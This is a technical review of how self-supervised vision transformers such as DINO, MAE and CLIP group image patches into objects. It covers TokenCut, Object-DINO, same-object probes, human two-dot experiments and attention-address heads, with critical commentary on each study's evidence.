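The [CLS] token's query gives one view of an image, but a vision transformer also computes a query, a key and a value for every patch in every head. Some methods ignore the [CLS] token and find objects by comparing patches to see which have similar vectors, without labels or further training.

### TokenCut

TokenCut takes the key vectors from the last layer of a DINO network and treats the patches as points in a graph. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Transformers for Unsupervised Object Discovery using Normalized Cut*, define the link between patches $i$ and $j$ by the cosine similarity of their keys:

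$$E_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \cos(k_i, k_j) \ge 0.2,\\ 10^{-5} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

TokenCut then looks for the split of the patches into two sets, $A$ and $B$, that minimises

$$\mathrm{Ncut}(A,B) = \frac{C(A,B)}{C(A,V)} + \frac{C(A,B)}{C(B,V)} .$$

$C(A,B)$ is the sum of the links between the two sets, and $C(A,V)$ is the sum of the links from $A$ to all patches, including those in $A$ itself. Without the denominators, minimizing $C(A,B)$ would often separate a single unusual patch from the rest.

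Suppose an image has four dog patches, eight grass patches and one flower patch. Every dog patch links to every dog patch (itself included), and the same goes for grass. Two links join the dog to the grass, and one joins the flower to the grass. Cutting off the flower breaks one link and cutting off the dog breaks two, so a plain count favours the flower. Ignoring the tiny links, the normalised scores are

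$$\text{flower: } \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{85} \approx 0.51, \qquad \text{dog: } \tfrac{2}{18} + \tfrac{2}{69} \approx 0.14,$$

and the dog wins.

An image with 196 patches has more than $10^{58}$ possible splits, far too many to try. The usual shortcut is to give each patch a real number $y_i$ instead of a side, and to solve

$$(D - E)\,y = \lambda D y ,$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix whose entry $d_i$ is the sum of patch $i$'s links. The smallest $\lambda$ is zero, and its solution gives every patch the same number, which separates nothing. The solution for the second smallest $\lambda$ gives similar numbers to patches with many links between them. TokenCut cuts at the average of these numbers.

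TokenCut treats the side that contains the largest number in absolute value as the object. This tends to be the side with fewer links, because the solution has to satisfy $\sum_i d_i y_i = 0$. If the dog patches all had one value and the other patches another, the dog's value would have to be $69/18 \approx 3.8$ times as large, with the opposite sign. A dog that filled most of the frame could therefore be labeled as background. Finally, TokenCut keeps only the connected region around the largest value and draws a box around it.

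The usual score for such boxes is CorLoc, the percentage of images in which the predicted box has a Jaccard similarity above 0.5 with at least one true box. Wang and colleagues compared three ways of finding the box with the same DINO network (ViT-S/16). LOST also compares patches, but starts from those with few links and expands from there.

| Method | VOC 2007 | VOC 2012 | COCO 20k |
|---|---|---|---|
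| [CLS] attention map | 45.8 | 46.2 | 42.1 |
| LOST | 61.9 | 64.0 | 50.7 |
| TokenCut | 68.8 | 72.1 | 58.8 |

The network contains considerably more information about where objects are than its [CLS] maps show. TokenCut's result doesn't depend much on the threshold, since every value from 0 to 0.3 gave between 67.4 and 68.8 on VOC 2007. It also doesn't depend on DINO's loss, because TokenCut still reached 66.2 with MoCo-v3.

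CorLoc is a lenient score for grouping, though, because one good box is enough even in a photograph of ten people. Wang and colleagues list overlapping objects among the failures, and TokenCut cannot tell connected objects apart. If two dogs stand well apart, it returns only one of them because it keeps one connected region, though the split itself may well have put both dogs on the same side. A longer version of the work, *TokenCut* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2022), extends the method to video by averaging the similarity of the patches' appearance with the similarity of their motion. For video, it keeps the whole foreground without trying to divide it. TokenCut therefore uses a relation between pairs of patches, which grouping requires, to select the foreground.

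### Object-DINO

TokenCut uses only keys, and only from the last layer. Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers*, looked at the queries, keys and values of every head in every layer. For each head their method, Object-DINO, computes three maps of how similar the patches are to one another:

$$A_r = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\tilde r\, \tilde r^{\top}}{\tau}\right), \qquad r \in \{q, k, v\}.$$

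The rows of $\tilde r$ are the patches' queries, keys or values, scaled to length one, and the temperature $\tau$ is 60. At such a high temperature, the largest softmax weight in a row can exceed the smallest by only about 3.4%. Each map is therefore more or less a rescaled table of cosine similarities rather than a concentrated attention map.

For each head, Object-DINO averages the three maps and turns the result into one list of numbers. A network with 12 layers of 12 heads gives 144 lists for each image. The k-means algorithm sorts these lists into five clusters, so that each list is closer to the average of its own cluster than to that of any other. Object-DINO then picks the cluster with the most last-layer heads and classifies all the heads in it as object-centric.

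Rawlekar and colleagues ran this on 4,000 images from COCO. Four of the 12 heads in the last layer (layer 11) were seldom in the chosen cluster. In one example, two of these heads miss parts of a man and the other two include a large part of the background. Many heads from layers 8 to 10 were regularly in the cluster.

Part of this result is circular, because picking the cluster with the most last-layer heads guarantees that the last layer will have the most object-centric heads. The result for layers 8 to 10 isn't circular, but it is weaker than it sounds. The clustering never uses an object's true outline, so a head joins the cluster because its map resembles those of certain last-layer heads. Neighbouring layers could have similar maps simply because each layer only adds to the vectors it receives. In a larger network with 24 layers, the strongly active heads were all in the last three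 layers, with ten of them in the last. The number of clusters is also fairly arbitrary. On the measure Rawlekar and colleagues used to choose it, where lower is better, every number from three to ten scored between 1.717 and 1.737.

The better test is whether the chosen heads find objects. Rawlekar and colleagues replaced TokenCut's similarities with those of the chosen heads and measured CorLoc:

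| Network | Method | VOC 2007 | VOC 2012 | COCO 20k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | TokenCut | 16.2 | 18.3 | 11.9 |
| DINOv2 | with Object-DINO | 25.7 | 30.7 | 19.7 |
| DINOv3 | TokenCut | 26.0 | 30.3 | 19.8 |
| DINOv3 | with Object-DINO | 30.8 | 36.0 | 23.4 |

The gains range from 3.6 to 12.4 points. With DINOv3, dropping the unsuitable last-layer heads accounts for only 0.7 to 1.5 points, and adding heads from earlier layers accounts for the rest.

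These gains are over a very weak baseline. TokenCut scored 68.8 on VOC 2007 with the original DINO, and even the plain [CLS] map scored 45.8, so 30.8 is a poor result. Rawlekar and colleagues don't explain the drop. It may come from using a threshold that was chosen for the original DINO and doesn't suit its successors, whose similarities may be spread differently. The comparison leaves out the original DINO, so it is unclear whether the additional heads would help where TokenCut already works well.

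Another measurement suggests that the last-layer heads differ less than the clustering implies. Adeli and colleagues compared each of the 12 last-layer heads in a DINOv3 network with the true outlines of objects, and found that the heads matched the outlines broadly equally well. This is more direct evidence than k-means because it uses the true outlines. The two results are compatible if the four rejected heads produce a different kind of map that fits objects almost as well. That would also explain why dropping those heads improved the results so little.

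Object-DINO has the same limitation as TokenCut. Rawlekar and colleagues say that Object-DINO separates foreground from background but doesn't divide the foreground into individual objects.

### Similarity is not attention

Neither method uses the attention weights that the network computes. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Image Segmentation in Foundation Model Era*, give the two formulas, which are easy to confuse:

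$$\alpha_{\text{CLS}} = q_{\text{CLS}} \cdot k^{\top}, \qquad A = k \cdot k^{\top}.$$

The left one compares the [CLS] token's query with the patches' keys, as the network does before its softmax. The right one compares keys with keys, which the network never does. Object-DINO adds query–query and value–value comparisons, which the network doesn't make either.

The difference can be arbitrarily large. Suppose the two dogs from the earlier example keep their keys, $(1,1)$ for dog A and $(1,-1)$ for dog B, but dog A's patches have the query $(2,-2)$ and dog B's have $(2,2)$. For both keys and queries, the cosine similarity is 1 between patches of the same dog and 0 between patches of different dogs, so both similarity maps separate the dogs perfectly. But dog A's query scores 4 against dog B's two patches and 0 against the other four, which are dog A's own two patches and the two grass patches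 with keys $(0,0)$. Each of dog A's patches therefore puts $2e^4/(2e^4+4)$, or about 96%, of its attention on dog B, and each of dog B's patches puts the same share on dog A. Someone who saw only the similarity maps would call this a grouping head, but it moves information between the groups.

This problem occurs in practice in CLIP, the network trained on image captions. Several methods described by Zhou and colleagues improve CLIP's segmentation by replacing its query–key attention with query–query, key–key or value–value similarity. One of them, MaskCLIP, lets each patch attend only to itself, and even that raised a standard segmentation score by 11%. The gains would have been much smaller if CLIP's own attention had already kept each patch within its object.

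Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, analysed the comparison that networks really make. The match between two tokens is $q_i \cdot k_j = x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j$, so everything depends on the matrix $W_Q^{\top} W_K$. A singular value decomposition splits it into separate terms:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_n \sigma_n\, (u_n \cdot x_i)(v_n \cdot x_j).$$

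Each term links a feature of the attending token, $u_n$, to a feature of the token it attends to, $v_n$. If $u_n$ and $v_n$ point in nearly the same direction, tokens attend to tokens like themselves. If the directions differ, tokens with one feature attend to tokens with another. For example, a token on an ear might attend to tokens on the body. Pan and colleagues found that in many vision transformers, especially those trained to classify, tokens in the early layers attend more to similar tokens. They point out that attending to dissimilar tokens can also be useful because it provides context.

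TokenCut and Object-DINO therefore show that the vectors the heads compute contain information about objects, but not that any head uses this information to determine where it attends.

### The objection from colour and texture

It is also possible that the information isn't about objects. Colour alone is enough to separate a brown dog from a green lawn, and TokenCut would get a perfect score for doing so. Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023), in *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention*, argue that self-attention groups image regions by the similarity of low-level features such as colour. They consider "attention" a misnomer because the modules do not single out what is salient, as human attention does.

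Their argument starts from the formula, in which the product of a query and a key measures how compatible two tokens are. Attention then shifts each token's vector towards those of its most compatible tokens. Repeated over many layers, this should produce groups of tokens with similar vectors. The weak point is the step from "compatible" to "similar". It holds only if queries and keys encode roughly the same features, and they don't in the last example with the two dogs.

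They also ran experiments. They made 1,800 images with four rows of simple shapes, in two alternating groups that differed in a single feature such as hue, orientation or size. For each channel (one coordinate) of an attention module's output, they averaged the values over each group of shapes and computed

$$GI = \frac{|A_1 - A_2|}{A_1 + A_2}.$$

In a standard vision transformer, the average index was above 0.2 in every layer, and above 0.6 for hue in the first layer. An index of 0.2 would result, for example, from outputs of 0.6 for one group and 0.4 for the other.

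This shows that the modules' outputs differ between red shapes and blue ones. It is weaker evidence of grouping, because a channel that only passed on each patch's own colour would score well without any exchange between patches. The formula also takes the absolute difference, so random variation pushes the score above zero. Mehrani and Tsotsos tested five families of network, none of them trained with DINO. That could matter, because the attention output in their networks mostly failed to highlight the odd one out in a grid of shapes, whereas the DINO face heads in Yamamoto and colleagues' study did respond to such oddities.

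Still, the objection applies to every CorLoc score above. Answering it requires images in which parts of one object look different, such as a person in a white shirt and black trousers, or in which separate objects look alike, such as two elephants side by side.

### Two dots on a photograph

Adeli and colleagues collected suitable data by asking people whether two dots lay on the same object. They published a first analysis in 2023 (*Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans*) and a second in 2026. Both use the same trials from the same 72 students, so the second isn't a replication.

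The students kept their eyes on a dot in the middle of a photograph. A second dot lay 3 or 6 degrees of visual angle away, either on the same object or on another one. They pressed a button for "same" or "different" as quickly as they could without losing accuracy. Each of the 255 photographs had four versions (same or different object, near or far), for a total of 1,020 trials, and each student saw each photograph in only one version. Adeli and colleagues matched the distances between the "same" and "different" versions so that students couldn't use distance to guess the answer.

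The students were right 90% of the time. They were faster when both dots lay on one object, and fastest when the dots were also close together. The distance between the dots hardly mattered when they lay on different objects. The students were slower when the dots lay on parts with different textures or when the picture contained several objects of one category, where appearance is misleading.

The 2023 analysis compared the patch under the outer dot with all other patches and measured how well the similarities matched the object's outline. The measure, AUC, is roughly the chance that a patch on the object scores higher than one off it, so guessing would give 0.5. Similarities between keys gave an AUC of 0.87 for DINOv2 and 0.80 for the original DINO. Queries did about as well as keys, although in Rawlekar and colleagues' comparison queries were the worst of the three for choosing heads.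 Two convolutional networks, which process images through local filters, scored about 0.61, even though one of them was trained with DINO.

*Affinity-based Attention* predicts reaction times with a simple algorithm that starts with the patch under the central dot. At each step it adds adjoining patches whose average similarity to the region so far is above a threshold, which it gradually lowers. The number of steps needed to reach the outer dot is the predicted reaction time. The network supplies only the pairwise similarities, which the algorithm uses to assemble patches into a whole. With DINOv2 queries, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.25 with the students' times, compared with 0.10 to 0.12 for the convolutional networks. The algorithm also predicted that distance would affect reaction times for dots on *different* objects, an effect people don't show.

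In 2026, Adeli and colleagues instead trained a small classifier to answer "same" or "different" from the last-layer vectors of the two patches. They trained it on about 30,000 pairs of dots in other photographs and tested it on the students' trials, where guessing would score 50%. A second readout predicted reaction times. Reaction times from one half of the students had a correlation of only 0.42 with those from the other half, so the last column gives each network's correlation divided by 0.42.

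| Network | Training | Same or different, % correct | Match with reaction times |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 ViT-B | Self-supervised, large dataset | 91.9 | 0.83 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | Self-supervised, large dataset | 89.0 | 0.77 |
| MAE ViT-B | Self-supervised, ImageNet | 80.7 | 0.74 |
| DINO ViT-B | Self-supervised, ImageNet | 76.5 | 0.71 |
| Supervised ViT-B | Labels, ImageNet | 70.6 | 0.59 |
| Supervised ConvNeXt-B (convolutional) | Labels, ImageNet | 60.0 | 0.47 |

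The three transformers trained on ImageNet are the most useful rows for assessing the objection. They have the same architecture and attention formula, but their accuracy ranges from 70.6% to 80.7%. If grouping by similarity followed from the formula, as Mehrani and Tsotsos argue, training should not make so much difference. DINOv3 is also about as accurate as the students on photographs where colour and texture are often a poor guide.

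This answer is good but incomplete. Neither analysis includes a baseline that uses only colour and texture, so it is unclear how many trials such a baseline would get right. The convolutional networks are a rough substitute, but their features are far from purely low-level. The original DINO, whose [CLS] maps started this line of research, has results closer to the supervised transformer's than to DINOv3's, so the strongest results come from later networks trained on more data and with objectives for the patches.

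### Copying the pattern of similarities

In another experiment in the 2026 study, Adeli and colleagues changed the similarities themselves. They took four networks trained with labels, two transformers and two convolutional networks, and retrained only the last block of each. The networks kept learning to classify ImageNet photographs, while an additional loss pushed each network's Gram matrix, the table of cosine similarities between all pairs of patches, towards DINOv3's. DINOv3's own training includes a term that keeps this matrix stable.

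Accuracy on the two-dot task rose by about 8 to 18 percentage points. For the two transformers, the match with human reaction times rose from 0.59 to 0.72 and 0.70. Retraining with the additional loss gave the same classification accuracy as retraining without it, so a general improvement in the networks does not explain these gains.

A control experiment makes this convincing. Adeli and colleagues also retrained the transformers to match DINOv3's [CLS] vector, which summarizes the whole image, instead of its Gram matrix. With the same teacher, the match with reaction times stayed at 0.59 for one network and was 0.58 for the other. The Gram matrix must therefore have helped by providing information about the relations between patches that the [CLS] vector didn't supply.

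Retraining only the last block was enough, which suggests that the earlier blocks of a supervised transformer already contain much of the necessary information. This would fit Walmer and colleagues' finding that such networks pick out the foreground in their middle layers and lose it in later ones. But the experiment changed the whole last block, so it doesn't identify a head that does the grouping. DINOv3's Gram matrix also reflects which patches share a category or a texture, and the students' trials include both pairs of objects from the same category and pairs from different categories. A network that had learned only to distinguish categories, such as dogs and sofas, would improve on many of these trials even if it couldn't tell one dog from another.

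## Testing whether two patches are coded as the same object

The two-dot experiments compared networks with people. Li and colleagues asked a related question without using human viewers: whether a simple formula can determine from two patch vectors if the patches lie on the same object. They also asked what kind of formula is needed, because an attention head can only use information in the right form.

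They used ADE20K, a collection of photographs with outlines of the objects, and divided each photograph into 1,369 patches. In each round of training, they drew 64 patches per photograph and trained probes on the pairs among them. They kept the vision transformer's weights fixed.

### Adding, sorting and multiplying

The linear probe gives each patch a score and adds the two scores:

$$\mathrm{IsSameObject}_{\text{lin}}(x,y) = \sigma(Wx + Wy + b).$$

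Here $x$ and $y$ are the patch vectors, the probe learns $W$ and $b$, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. This probe can't tell whether two patches are on the same dog or on different dogs. If each patch of dog A scores 3 and each patch of dog B scores 1, a pair on dog A totals 6, a pair on dog B totals 2, and a mixed pair totals 4. The mixed total is always halfway between the other two, so no cut-off can put both same-dog pairs on one side and the mixed pair on the other.

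The pointwise probe sorts each patch into a category and then checks whether the categories match:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_c x + b), \qquad q = \mathrm{softmax}(W_c y + b), \qquad \mathrm{IsSameObject}_{\text{point}}(x,y) = p^{\top} q .$$

Li and colleagues trained one version on object classes, such as "car", and another on the individual objects in each photograph.

The quadratic probe multiplies features of one patch by features of the other:

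$$\mathrm{IsSameObject}_{\text{quad}}(x,y) = \sigma(x^{\top} W_1^{\top} W_2\, y + b).$$

If one feature is $+1$ on dog A and $-1$ on dog B, the product of its values on two patches is $+1$ when they show the same dog and $-1$ when they show different dogs. An attention head's query-key score has the same form as the quadratic probe, with $W_Q$ and $W_K$ in place of $W_1$ and $W_2$. If the probe can decode whether two patches belong to the same object, a head in the next layer could in principle use that information to attend within an object.

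The probe differs from an attention head in two ways. It learns its matrices from labelled pairs, while a head's matrices come from pretraining. It is also symmetric, because $W_2$ is a copy of $W_1$ with the signs of some rows flipped. When Li and colleagues replaced the probe's matrices with the next layer's query and key matrices, the results were worse. That comparison seems to have pooled all the heads in a layer, so it could have missed a single head that performs well.

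In DINOv2-Large, the quadratic probe outperformed all the others from the middle layers onward. It also outperformed a version that multiplies each coordinate only by its own counterpart, so the signal is spread over many coordinates. Li and colleagues conclude that the network codes a relation between patches rather than a label for each patch. This matters for grouping because pairwise scores, unlike labels, don't guarantee that the relation is transitive. However, the pointwise probe might have failed even if each patch vector did identify its object, because it had to sort patches into ten slots with no fixed meaning, using one linear map for all photographs.

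*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, found the same advantage for products when probes had to identify which colour goes with which shape. The study tested DINOv2-Large on images with 18 coloured shapes, chosen from 64 possible combinations of colour and shape. From the [CLS] vector, a linear probe recovered 14.3% of the information about which combinations were present, a quadratic probe 44.9% and a deep network 48.5%. A probe with access to all the patch vectors recovered 92.2%.

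The [CLS] token therefore loses about half of the information about which features belong together, which fits its tendency to merge objects. The high figure for the patches is weaker evidence than it looks, because a patch on a red square can contain both "red" and "square" without any link to other patches.

### What the accuracy measures

The quadratic probe's best results, against the 72.6% for always answering "different", were:

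| Network | Best layer (0 = first, 1 = last) | Accuracy (%) | Share of the baseline's errors removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | 1.00 | 86.7 | 51 |
| DINOv2-Large | 0.78 | 90.2 | 64 |
| DINOv2-Giant | 0.77 | 88.8 | 59 |
| Supervised ViT-L | 0.39 | 84.2 | 42 |
| CLIP ViT-L | 0.65 | 82.9 | 38 |
| MAE ViT-L | 0.13 | 76.3 | 14 |

MAE performs far worse than the other networks. All of these networks are vision transformers, so Li and colleagues infer that networks acquire object binding through particular training objectives.

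The task barely tests whether a network can tell individual objects apart, though. In *Objects as Addresses* (2026), Sabri, Bilodeau and colleagues reconstructed the procedure and found that only 1.0% of the pairs come from two objects of the same class. A probe that read only each patch's class, and read it perfectly, would be right about 99% of the time, so an accuracy of 90.2% is compatible with a network that can't tell one car from another. Li and colleagues' evidence against this is that the quadratic probe beat the class probe, but the comparison is weak because their class probe was an imperfect classifier.

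### Identical red cars

To test whether the model distinguishes individual objects that look alike, Li and colleagues made a picture with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. They plotted the quadratic probe's scores layer by layer in DINOv2-Large. In early layers, patches matched others with a similar surface, so the cars matched the red hull of the boat. In middle layers, patches matched mainly their own vehicle. In later layers, all the red cars increasingly matched one another.

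A simpler picture with two identical cars and a boat shows the trade-off more clearly. Before layer 12 (of 24), pairs with one patch on each car scored near 0, as they should, but many pairs on a single car scored only around 0.5. In deeper layers, the single-car pairs moved towards 1, but so did the pairs split between the cars, and by the last layer many of those scored close to 1.

The network must use position to help separate the identical cars. If two patches had the same pixels and the network added no information about position, their vectors would be equal. In every layer, they would then have equal queries, attend to the same tokens with the same weights, and receive the same output. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found that a linear probe got markedly worse at reading a patch's coordinates at layer 21. They interpret this to mean that the network discards position once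 it no longer needs it to keep objects apart.

They also placed four identical cars in one image and subtracted the vector of each patch on the first car from the vector of the matching patch on each other car. The differences formed three clean clusters, one for each of the other cars. They take this as evidence that the model encodes object identity in a few dimensions. But patch coordinates alone would produce the same clusters, because every patch on a given car has the same displacement from its counterpart on the first car.

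The claim that later layers merge objects of the same class has the weakest evidence: a few constructed images and probes trained on very few same-class pairs. That training gives a probe little practice in separating two cars, so its failure in late layers doesn't show that the information is gone.

### Whether the network uses the signal

If attention uses the same-object signal, patches should attend more to patches that the probe places on the same object. In the picture with two cars and a boat, Li and colleagues compared the probe's scores at one layer with the attention weights at the next. The correlations in two middle layers were 0.163 and 0.201, so the scores account for about 3% and 4% of the variation in attention. Li and colleagues expected a modest correlation because attention does many other things. Distance could explain some of the correlation, since nearby patches tend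 to be on the same object and many heads attend to nearby patches.

Li and colleagues ran a stronger test by shuffling the same-object signal among the patches. They did this at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, on the part of each vector that the probe uses. They then retrained simple segmentation classifiers on the resulting vectors and recomputed the DINO loss.

| Measure | No shuffling | Half of the patches | All patches |
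|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation by class (IoU, %) | 44.14 | 41.03 | 39.20 |
| Segmentation by individual object (IoU, %) | 35.14 | 31.39 | 28.19 |
| DINO loss | 0.6182 | 0.6591 | 0.6749 |

Shuffling everything reduced the score for individual objects by 20% and the score for classes by 11%, as one would expect if the shuffled part mattered more for telling objects apart. The loss depends only on the [CLS] output, so its rise means that later layers must pass on something that the shuffling disturbed. A useful control would be to shuffle an unrelated part of the same size within the vectors.

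Li and colleagues also did the opposite, using the true outlines to replace each patch's probe-related part with the average over its object. The score for individual objects rose from 35.14% to 37.02%, while the score for classes fell slightly, to 43.59%. The gain is small for an intervention that supplies the correct answer. Their work leaves the causal link to performance open, and it assumes that a vector splits cleanly into "features" and "binding". Huang and colleagues likewise don't test whether the network uses what their probes detect.

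### The signal fades with distance

Singal reused the quadratic probe to ask which pairs it gets right. He trained it on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs, and then looked only at pairs on the same object. For DINOv3-Large, the average probability of "same" was:

| Steps apart | Objects of 8–16 patches | 16–32 patches | 32–64 patches | 64 patches or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
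| 0–3 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 3–6 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 6–10 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10–15 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 15–22 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| 22–32 | – | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

Within each column the probability falls with distance, apart from the 0.62 at the bottom of the second, which comes from few pairs. Within each row the values are mostly close, so distance matters much more than size. Singal describes the fall with

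$$P(\text{same} \mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c,$$

where $d$ is the distance in patches, $\lambda$ sets how quickly the probability falls, and $c$ is a floor that it approaches but does not cross.

The last column illustrates this. Here $d$ is the middle of each distance band, with $a = 0.30$, $\lambda = 7.8$ and $c = 0.49$. At $d = 1.5$ the formula gives $0.30 \times 0.83 + 0.49 = 0.74$. At $d = 8$ it gives $0.30 \times 0.36 + 0.49 = 0.60$, and at $d = 27$ it gives about 0.01 above the floor $c$. All six values are within about 0.01 of those in the table.

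The floor is harder to interpret than the fall. Singal reads it as a link between distant patches that doesn't depend on distance, and notes that it is far above chance at some layers. But a probe trained on balanced pairs would output 0.5 if it had no information, so 0.50 for the most distant patches of a large object may just mean that the probe has no information about whether they belong to the same object. Judging the floor would require the average probability for patches on *different* objects at the same distances.

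The fall with distance explains why the probe did worse on large objects. It recognised 97.5% of same-object pairs on objects of two to four patches, but only 61.6% on objects of 64 patches or more. Two random points in a square are about half a side apart on average, so a typical pair on an object 20 patches wide is about ten patches apart, well into the range where recognition falls. Occlusion made no difference once Singal compared objects of similar size.

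Singal says some fall with distance is almost expected, because nearby patches have similar features anyway. The fitted $\lambda$ changes with the type of probe and the choice of distance bands, and straight-line distance is a poor measure for a curved object such as a snake. The cause of the fall is still unknown. The pattern recurred on COCO for both DINOv3 ($\lambda \approx 5.5$, $c \approx 0.43$) and CLIP ($\lambda \approx 7.6$, $c \approx 0.42$).

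### Two objects of one class

The gap of 12 to 13 points between pairs of objects of the same class and pairs of different classes was still 12.6 points after matching for distance, which controls for the possibility that two chairs stand closer together than a chair and a lamp. After matching for size, it was 13.1 points. On COCO the gap was 10.5 points, and it rose to 27.8 for objects of fewer than 24 patches.

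The gap for plain cosine similarity is only about half as large, so Singal concludes that the probe detects a relation beyond similarity. That may be right, but a larger gap means that class affects the probe's output *more*, and the probe could have acquired this dependence in training. In most photographs, a difference in class is strong evidence that two patches lie on different objects, so a probe trained on such pairs learns to rely on it.

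The gap's size at different depths doesn't fit the red-car test well. If DINOv2 merged objects by class in its later layers, the gap should be largest there. Singal found the largest gap halfway through the network (13.5 points) and the smallest at the end (4.0 points). He measured only four layers and calls this comparison exploratory, but it covers many more images than the red-car test, which used a few constructed ones rather than photographs.

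### MAE and the difference between selection and grouping

MAE, which learns by filling in hidden patches, at first seems to select the foreground without grouping its patches into objects. Walmer and colleagues found that its [CLS] maps match the foreground about as well as DINO's. In *From Local Cues to Global Percepts*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) found a single direction in MAE's activations that separates figure from background across 1,495 photographs. Yet the same-object probe beat the baseline by only 3.7 points, and in Singal's test on COCO, MAE had an AUC of 0.54, where guessing gives 0.5.

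Attention between patches seemed consistent with this. In *Learning with Unmasked Tokens Drives Stronger Vision Learners*, Kim (2023) plotted the last-layer attention of single patches in MAE. A patch on a turtle attended to nearby patches rather than the whole turtle, and a background patch also attended only to its surroundings.

These results come from different settings. Walmer and colleagues used the [CLS] token's attention in the best head of each layer of a ViT-B, while Li and colleagues used patch vectors from a ViT-L and crowded scenes. Li and colleagues also gave their DINOv2 networks the whole photograph, but gave CLIP, and apparently MAE, separate crops, so no head in those models could have linked the parts of a car that extended over two crops.

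Later tests with objects of the same kind gave the opposite result. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) trained the same quadratic probe on images with two identical blobs of one colour, placed close together. Guessing would score about 50%. MAE reached 99.0%, DINOv2 98.7%, a supervised network 95.5% and the original DINO 91.2%. So MAE's vectors can contain the relation in a form the probe can read, at least in very simple images.

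Sabri and colleagues used photographs and stricter controls. They only paired patches that lie on objects of the same class in the same image, such as two zebras. They matched each pair within one zebra to a pair across the two zebras with the same displacement, for example three steps down and one across, so neither class nor distance can reveal whether two patches belong to the same object. Before this matching, distance alone reached an AUC of 0.79 on COCO.

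They trained no probe. They chose the best layer and head for each measure on 102 images from PASCAL VOC and then tested that choice on other images. On 1,414 COCO images the AUCs were:

| Network (ViT-B) | Similarity of patch vectors | Similarity of values | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 0.586 | 0.588 | 0.608 |
| DINOv2 | 0.565 | 0.616 | 0.738 |
| DINOv3 | 0.602 | 0.606 | 0.765 |
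| MAE | 0.610 | 0.659 | 0.765 |
| CLIP | 0.611 | 0.631 | 0.746 |
| Supervised | 0.594 | 0.592 | 0.625 |

MAE's best head separates individuals as well as DINOv3's, and the original DINO is the weakest of the six models. MAE also did better than DINO in the two-dot task.

MAE's poor result in Li and colleagues' test probably has more to do with how it represents object classes. Walmer and colleagues averaged the patch vectors over each object in COCO and clustered the averages, and MAE's clusters matched the object classes much less well than those of DINO or the supervised network. This would lower MAE's score on a test in which 99% of the pairs can be solved by knowing the objects' classes.

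That doesn't explain Singal's 0.54, which is too low for the probe to have used distance much. MAE must represent position, because it has to fill in patches at particular places. The probe may have failed to detect a usable signal at the one layer he tested.

MAE seems to distinguish individual objects fairly well but classes poorly, so it is not a good example of selection without grouping. The original DINO comes closer, because its [CLS] maps follow the foreground while its heads barely separate two objects of the same class.

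### Heads that follow an outline

The outline of an object is one possible source of a same-object signal. Tartaglini and Lepori looked for heads that respond when a contour continues from one patch to the next. They moved one patch on the edge of a blob into and out of alignment and measured how strongly its neighbours attended to it. They divided this attention by the attention the same patch received after they rotated it, which keeps its pixels but breaks the contour.

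Some heads attended much more when the contour was intact. Most were in the first four layers, and largely the same heads responded to blobs, open curves and objects in photographs (average correlation between datasets 0.66). These heads can only link neighbours, which would fit the strong short-distance links in Singal's table.

Replacing the output of the top five heads with its average lowered the same-object probe's accuracy, often by more for intact blobs than for scrambled ones. Tartaglini and Lepori call this result somewhat preliminary. Their main comparison uses the layer with the most selective effect in each network, which makes the effect look stronger than it is in a typical layer. Continuity also explains only part of the probe's accuracy, which was still 81% to 87% on blobs with scrambled patches.

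### Heads that read from one place per object

The heads that Sabri and colleagues found work differently. For each patch they computed the average position of the patches it attends to, which they call its attention address:

$$\mu_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, p_j ,$$

where $p_j$ is the row and column of patch $j$, and the weights cover image patches only. In head 2 of layer 10 in DINOv2, patches of one object tend to have nearly the same address, even if they look different and hardly attend to one another.

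In COCO photographs with several people, they paired one body part with another, either from the same person or from someone else. The two-number address separated same-person pairs from different-person pairs with an AUC of 0.935, compared with 0.651 for cosine similarity between the full 768-number patch vectors. They also pasted two identical copies of a zebra into a photograph, and the copies got different addresses. When they moved one copy, its address shifted by 4.7 patches on average, while the other copy's shifted by 1.0. So a late layer does separate identical objects, contrary to what the red-car test suggested.

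The mechanism depends on position. Sabri and colleagues averaged the keys at each place in the grid over many images and found that a quadratic function of row $r$ and column $c$ described most of their variation. A query therefore gives each place a score of roughly

$$S(r,c) = a_1 c + a_2 c^2 + a_3 r + a_4 r^2 + a_5 rc ,$$

plus a part that depends on the image. The five coefficients, which they call the spatial request, are fixed linear functions of the query. Suppose only the column terms matter and $a_2 = -1$. With $a_1 = 2$ the score peaks at $c = 1$, to the right of the centre, and with $a_1 = -2$ it peaks at $c = -1$, to the left. If the patches of the left zebra have the second kind of query and those of the right zebra the first, each zebra's patches read from their own side.

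This weakens Li and colleagues' case against labels. A query is a linear function of the normalised patch vector, so each patch seems to contain a few numbers that indicate roughly where its object is. Patches with the same label form a group, so the same-object relation is transitive, at least as far as the labels agree. When Sabri and colleagues clustered patches by their spatial requests, the groups matched the true objects with a score of 0.615, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Clustering the final patch vectors scored 0.289, and clustering plain coordinates scored 0.325. The scores exclude the background, which the method broke into fragments.

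At the heads that best separate individuals, the values indicated an object's class better than which individual it was. A patch on one zebra attends mainly to that zebra, but the information it receives may be more about zebras in general than about that animal.

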